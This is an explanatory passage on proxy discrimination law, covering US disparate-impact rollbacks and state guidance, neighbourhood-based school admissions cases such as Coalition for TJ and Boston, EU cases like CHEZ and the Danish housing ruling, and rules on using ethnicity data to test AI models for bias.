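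The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has its own regulations on how to prove such claims. In January, it proposed to repeal them (HUD, 2026). Repeal would remove the department's framework for weighing the evidence but would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

Other federal agencies have withdrawn disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

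Borrowers with student loans, car loans or credit cards now depend mainly on state law. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, published joint guidance on discrimination. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that civil rights laws cover both intentional discrimination and unjustified effects, and that federal agencies can't rewrite those laws. NFHA (2026), the fair-housing group behind the first lawsuit, notes that the guidance covers lending. The guidance creates no new obligations, but in it the states tell lenders that they intend to keep enforcing the existing ones. Massachusetts's case against Earnest, which was based on unequal results, shows how a state can challenge a lender's use of a school average without proving intent.

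State laws differ widely. New Jersey's rules apply disparate impact to lending standards such as credit history and income thresholds. JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* explains that a practice with a legitimate purpose can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists. According to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' association, Illinois has also moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. Texas's AI law, by contrast, forbids only intentional discrimination, which unequal results can't prove on their own, according to the National Law Review.

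A lender that operates nationally may keep testing its models for unequal effects despite the CFPB's rule. One commenter told the CFPB that the rule was unlikely to change banks' compliance programmes much, because private claimants and states could still sue.

### When a neighbourhood criterion favours minorities

The law on proxies also affects selective schools and universities that want a more diverse intake. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered applicants' race. Chief Justice Roberts warned against evasion, writing that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". But the Court did not decide whether a school may choose neutral criteria, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, to increase diversity.

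A neighbourhood quota can change the racial make-up of a school considerably in a segregated town. Suppose a school has 100 places, each of the five neighbourhoods supplies a fifth of the applicants, and members of the protected class do as well as their neighbours. The school first admits the best scorers in the whole town, then switches to 20 places for each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Class share | Places by town-wide score | Places by quota |
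|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40 | 20 |
| B | 10% | 30 | 20 |
| C | 15% | 20 | 20 |
| D | 40% | 5 | 20 |
| E | 80% | 5 | 20 |
| Places won by members | | 14 | 30 |
| Places won by others | | 86 | 70 |

Others lose 16 places, so they can argue that the quota harmed them as a group. The school can reply that these applicants make up 70% of the pool and still get 70% of the places. Much of the litigation depends on which comparison a court uses.

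*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* concerned Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the board dropped the entrance tests and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy because their share of offers was still higher than their share of applicants, which was 49%.

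The court also found no intent to discriminate. The board had followed its usual procedures, described its aims in race-neutral terms and had not used demographic models to justify the policy, according to Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ*. Even if the board did want more Black and Hispanic pupils, the court said, the Supreme Court had "consistently declined to find constitutionally suspect" neutral measures with that aim. Education Week's *Supreme Court Declines Case on Selective High School* (2024) quotes the passage.

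Boston used neighbourhoods more directly. For the 2021–22 school year, its three selective schools gave a fifth of their places to the pupils with the best grades in the city and divided the rest among zip codes, ranking pupils by grades within each. White pupils' share of places fell from 40% to 31%, and Asian pupils' from 21% to 18%. Atlanta Black Star reports that in December 2023 the First Circuit found no disparate impact, because both groups' share of places was still much larger than their share of applicants. Walsh (2024), in *High Court Won’t Review School Admissions Policy That Sought to Boost Diversity*, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. School Committee* a year later, with two justices dissenting.

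The challengers argue that such plans achieve racial balancing by other means. National Review's *Supreme Court should revisit racial equity in high-school admissions* warns that the plans would make the Court's ban on racial balancing ineffective. Justice Alito objected specifically to the Fourth Circuit's comparison. Under that test, a group that does well has no claim until its share of places falls below its share of applicants, so officials could deliberately take many places from it without breaking the law. In the table, the school could cut the others from 86 places to 70 for openly racial reasons and still pass the test.

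Defenders answer that every applicant faces the same criteria, and that a school may want to reach talented pupils whose neighbourhoods it has overlooked. *Civil Rights Groups Pleased by Supreme Court Decision*, from the Asian American civil rights organisation Advancing Justice – AAJC, points out that Boston's plan also helped low-income Asian American pupils. Judging a plan against the previous year's results would also protect whatever advantages the old system gave. This is a good reason not to treat every fall in a group's share as discrimination, but it doesn't answer Alito's objection about openly racial motives.

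Boston has since replaced zip codes with tiers based on geography and socioeconomic conditions. *Parents challenge Boston's tier-based school admissions as unconstitutional* (Caruso, 2026) reports that the same coalition sued again, arguing that the tiers are a proxy for race. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 19 March 2026, finding that it differed little from the earlier one (Bloomberg Law, *Exclusive Boston Public Schools Survive Second Race Bias Suit*, 2026). K-12 Dive reports that parents in a Maryland case have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether challengers must first show that a policy reduced a group's representation.

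### Federal pressure and the Landscape tool

The Justice Department sides with the challengers. In a memorandum of 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned recipients of federal money against "unlawful proxies", which are neutral criteria that an organisation chooses because they correlate with a protected characteristic, or uses in order to advantage or disadvantage people by that characteristic. One example is recruiting from particular areas or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up. DLA Piper's *DOJ memo provides guidance on prohibited discrimination practices for federal contractors* (2025) notes that the memorandum isn't legally binding. The memorandum also conflicts with the Fourth Circuit's view that schools may use neutral measures to increase diversity.

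The CFPB later used almost the same wording for credit. The test is the same, but intent is much easier to prove for a school board than for a lender's model, because a board debates its plan in public and leaves minutes and emails, whereas a training algorithm produces only coefficients. The test can therefore catch a school that openly chooses a proxy to help minorities but miss a model that finds a proxy that disadvantages them.

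In September 2025 the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, withdrew a tool called Landscape. It had given admissions officers information about each applicant's school and neighbourhood, such as typical test scores, family income and crime, but not the applicant's race. The College Board cited changes in federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information.

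A college could have used Landscape to guess an applicant's race, treating a poor neighbourhood as a sign that the applicant was Black or Hispanic. Under the memorandum, this would be an unlawful proxy. The college could also have used Landscape to judge what an applicant had achieved with the teaching available, for example by seeing that a score of 1300 came from a school where the average was 1000. The figures would be the same in both cases, so a court would need evidence of how the college used them.

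### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 distinguishes between *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, and *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it can almost never justify direct discrimination. Neither kind requires an intention to discriminate.

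The leading case on neighbourhoods is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (C-83/14), which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 16 July 2015. An electricity company in Dupnitsa normally put meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one mostly Roma district it put them at six or seven metres, where residents could not read them. The company said it did this because people there often tampered with meters. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district but wasn't Roma, complained.

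The Court held that Nikolova could claim discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. In the town example, this principle would protect the 40 non-members in E as well as the 160 members. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and its Equality Act has included it for cases of indirect discrimination since January 2024.

The Court left the Bulgarian court to decide which kind of discrimination had occurred. If the company had chosen the district for reasons connected with its residents' ethnic origin, the discrimination was direct. The Court pointed to evidence such as the company's remarks that Roma people were responsible for most of the tampering. Otherwise the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that no less harmful method would prevent tampering and that the practice was proportionate to that aim.

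Under European law, a model that finds a neighbourhood proxy unprompted would usually fall under indirect discrimination. A lender could cite predicting default as a legitimate aim, but it would also have to show that it needed the neighbourhood average to do so. That would be difficult if the applicants' own finances predicted default equally well. The CFPB removed the equivalent test from Regulation B.

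### Denmark's housing areas

Danish housing law makes residents' ethnic background part of the rule itself, whereas in *CHEZ* the ethnic make-up of the district was a fact about the place. The law classes a large social housing estate as a vulnerable area if it meets at least two of four criteria on employment, education, income and crime. If more than half the residents are also immigrants from non-Western countries or their descendants, the estate becomes a "parallel society", and after five years a "transformation area". The landlord must then reduce family social housing to at most 40% of the homes on the estate, which can mean ending tenants' leases.

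Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the law. It could treat two estates with equally severe social problems differently because one had 55% non-Western residents and the other 45%. Everyone on the first estate, including Danish tenants, would bear the consequences. In the town, neighbourhood E would meet the threshold, but D would not.

In February 2025 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the Danish law discriminates directly. On 18 December 2025 the Court held in case C-417/23 that the law may discriminate on grounds of ethnic origin, directly or indirectly, and left the final decision to the Danish court. The law can still be discriminatory even though it applies to every tenant on an estate, whatever their origin.

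In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15), a 2017 case about a Danish car loan, the Court had been less willing to infer ethnicity from a single fact. The lender asked a Danish citizen for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth alone doesn't establish a person's ethnic origin and the lender's rule didn't single out a particular ethnic group. A borrower who challenges the use of a neighbourhood average would therefore need to show which ethnic group it disadvantages.

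For insurance, the European Commission makes a distinction close to the one between the town's two cases. The Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (C-236/09) in 2011 that insurers could no longer set different prices for men and women. The Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep using features that correlate with sex if those features are risk factors in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if more men than women drive such cars. An average that predicts claims only because it reveals sex would fail this standard.

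### Inherently discriminatory algorithms

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that some algorithms discriminate directly even if nobody intended it. It focuses on proxies inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, of which pregnancy is the standard example. In *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although most women are not pregnant at any given time.

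One proposed legal test would require a claimant to prove both proxy use and a high enough proxy capacity. If the claimant succeeded, the developer generally couldn't plead a legitimate aim. The test suits machine learning because a claimant can prove both parts without evidence of what anyone was thinking.

The main difficulty is deciding how closely a proxy must match the protected attribute. The UK Supreme Court has taken a strict view. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery refused to make a cake with a message supporting same-sex marriage. The court held that support for same-sex marriage isn't a proxy for sexual orientation, because people of every orientation support it. Under this kind of test, the name of a single-sex school would count as a proxy for sex, but living in a neighbourhood that is 80% Roma would not count as a proxy for being Roma, because one resident in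 five is not.

A looser standard for direct discrimination would cover more algorithms, but their users could no longer justify them. A flood insurer might use an area average that measures a real risk but also happens to identify ethnicity well. If the law treated this as direct discrimination, the insurer would have to drop the average, however accurately it measured the risk. Most school and neighbourhood averages therefore fit better under indirect discrimination, where a court can weigh the reason for using them. Weerts and colleagues' test is more useful when a model combines many features into a nearly perfect substitute for the attribute.

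Hellman's objection applies here too, since judges would still have to decide how much capacity and use the law should tolerate.

### Using the attribute to find proxies

A developer usually needs the forbidden attribute to separate Case 1 from Case 2, or to average membership out of a model's predictions. American lenders often can't collect it, because Regulation B forbids them to ask most applicants about race. The exceptions include certain self-tests for discrimination and mortgages, for which many lenders must record race. NCLC notes that the 2026 rule left the provisions on requesting information unchanged.

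Training on race is also a problem because the law bars creditors from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender could argue that averaging out complies with this ban because the final prediction doesn't depend on the applicant's own race, but the lender would still have used race to design the formula. The CFPB has also said that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns to the extent that it makes lenders balance outcomes by race. A lender would have a better defence if it used race only to remove the proxy's effect, without aiming for equal approval rates.

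In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The list does not include sex or age, so developers can test for discrimination on those grounds more easily. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) concluded that the GDPR will often stop organisations from using ethnicity data to check an AI system for discrimination. They write that a new exception could protect people from discrimination by allowing better tests, but that storing data on people's ethnicity invades their privacy and creates a risk of leaks and misuse.

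The EU's AI Act created a narrow exception in 2024. Article 10(5) allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties and delete it once the bias has been corrected. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, set life and health insurance prices or decide school admissions. Motor insurance isn't on the list, so an insurer with a postcode model like the British ones could not rely on the exception.

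The deletion requirement may also make it harder for developers to monitor proxies. A proxy can regain its influence whenever a lender retrains its model on new borrowers, and a lender that has deleted its ethnicity data would have to collect more to check whether this has happened.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to widen the exception in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change would let organisations that use AI systems process the data, not just those that build them, and would cover systems outside the high-risk list. The package would also postpone the Act's high-risk requirements, originally due to apply from August 2026.
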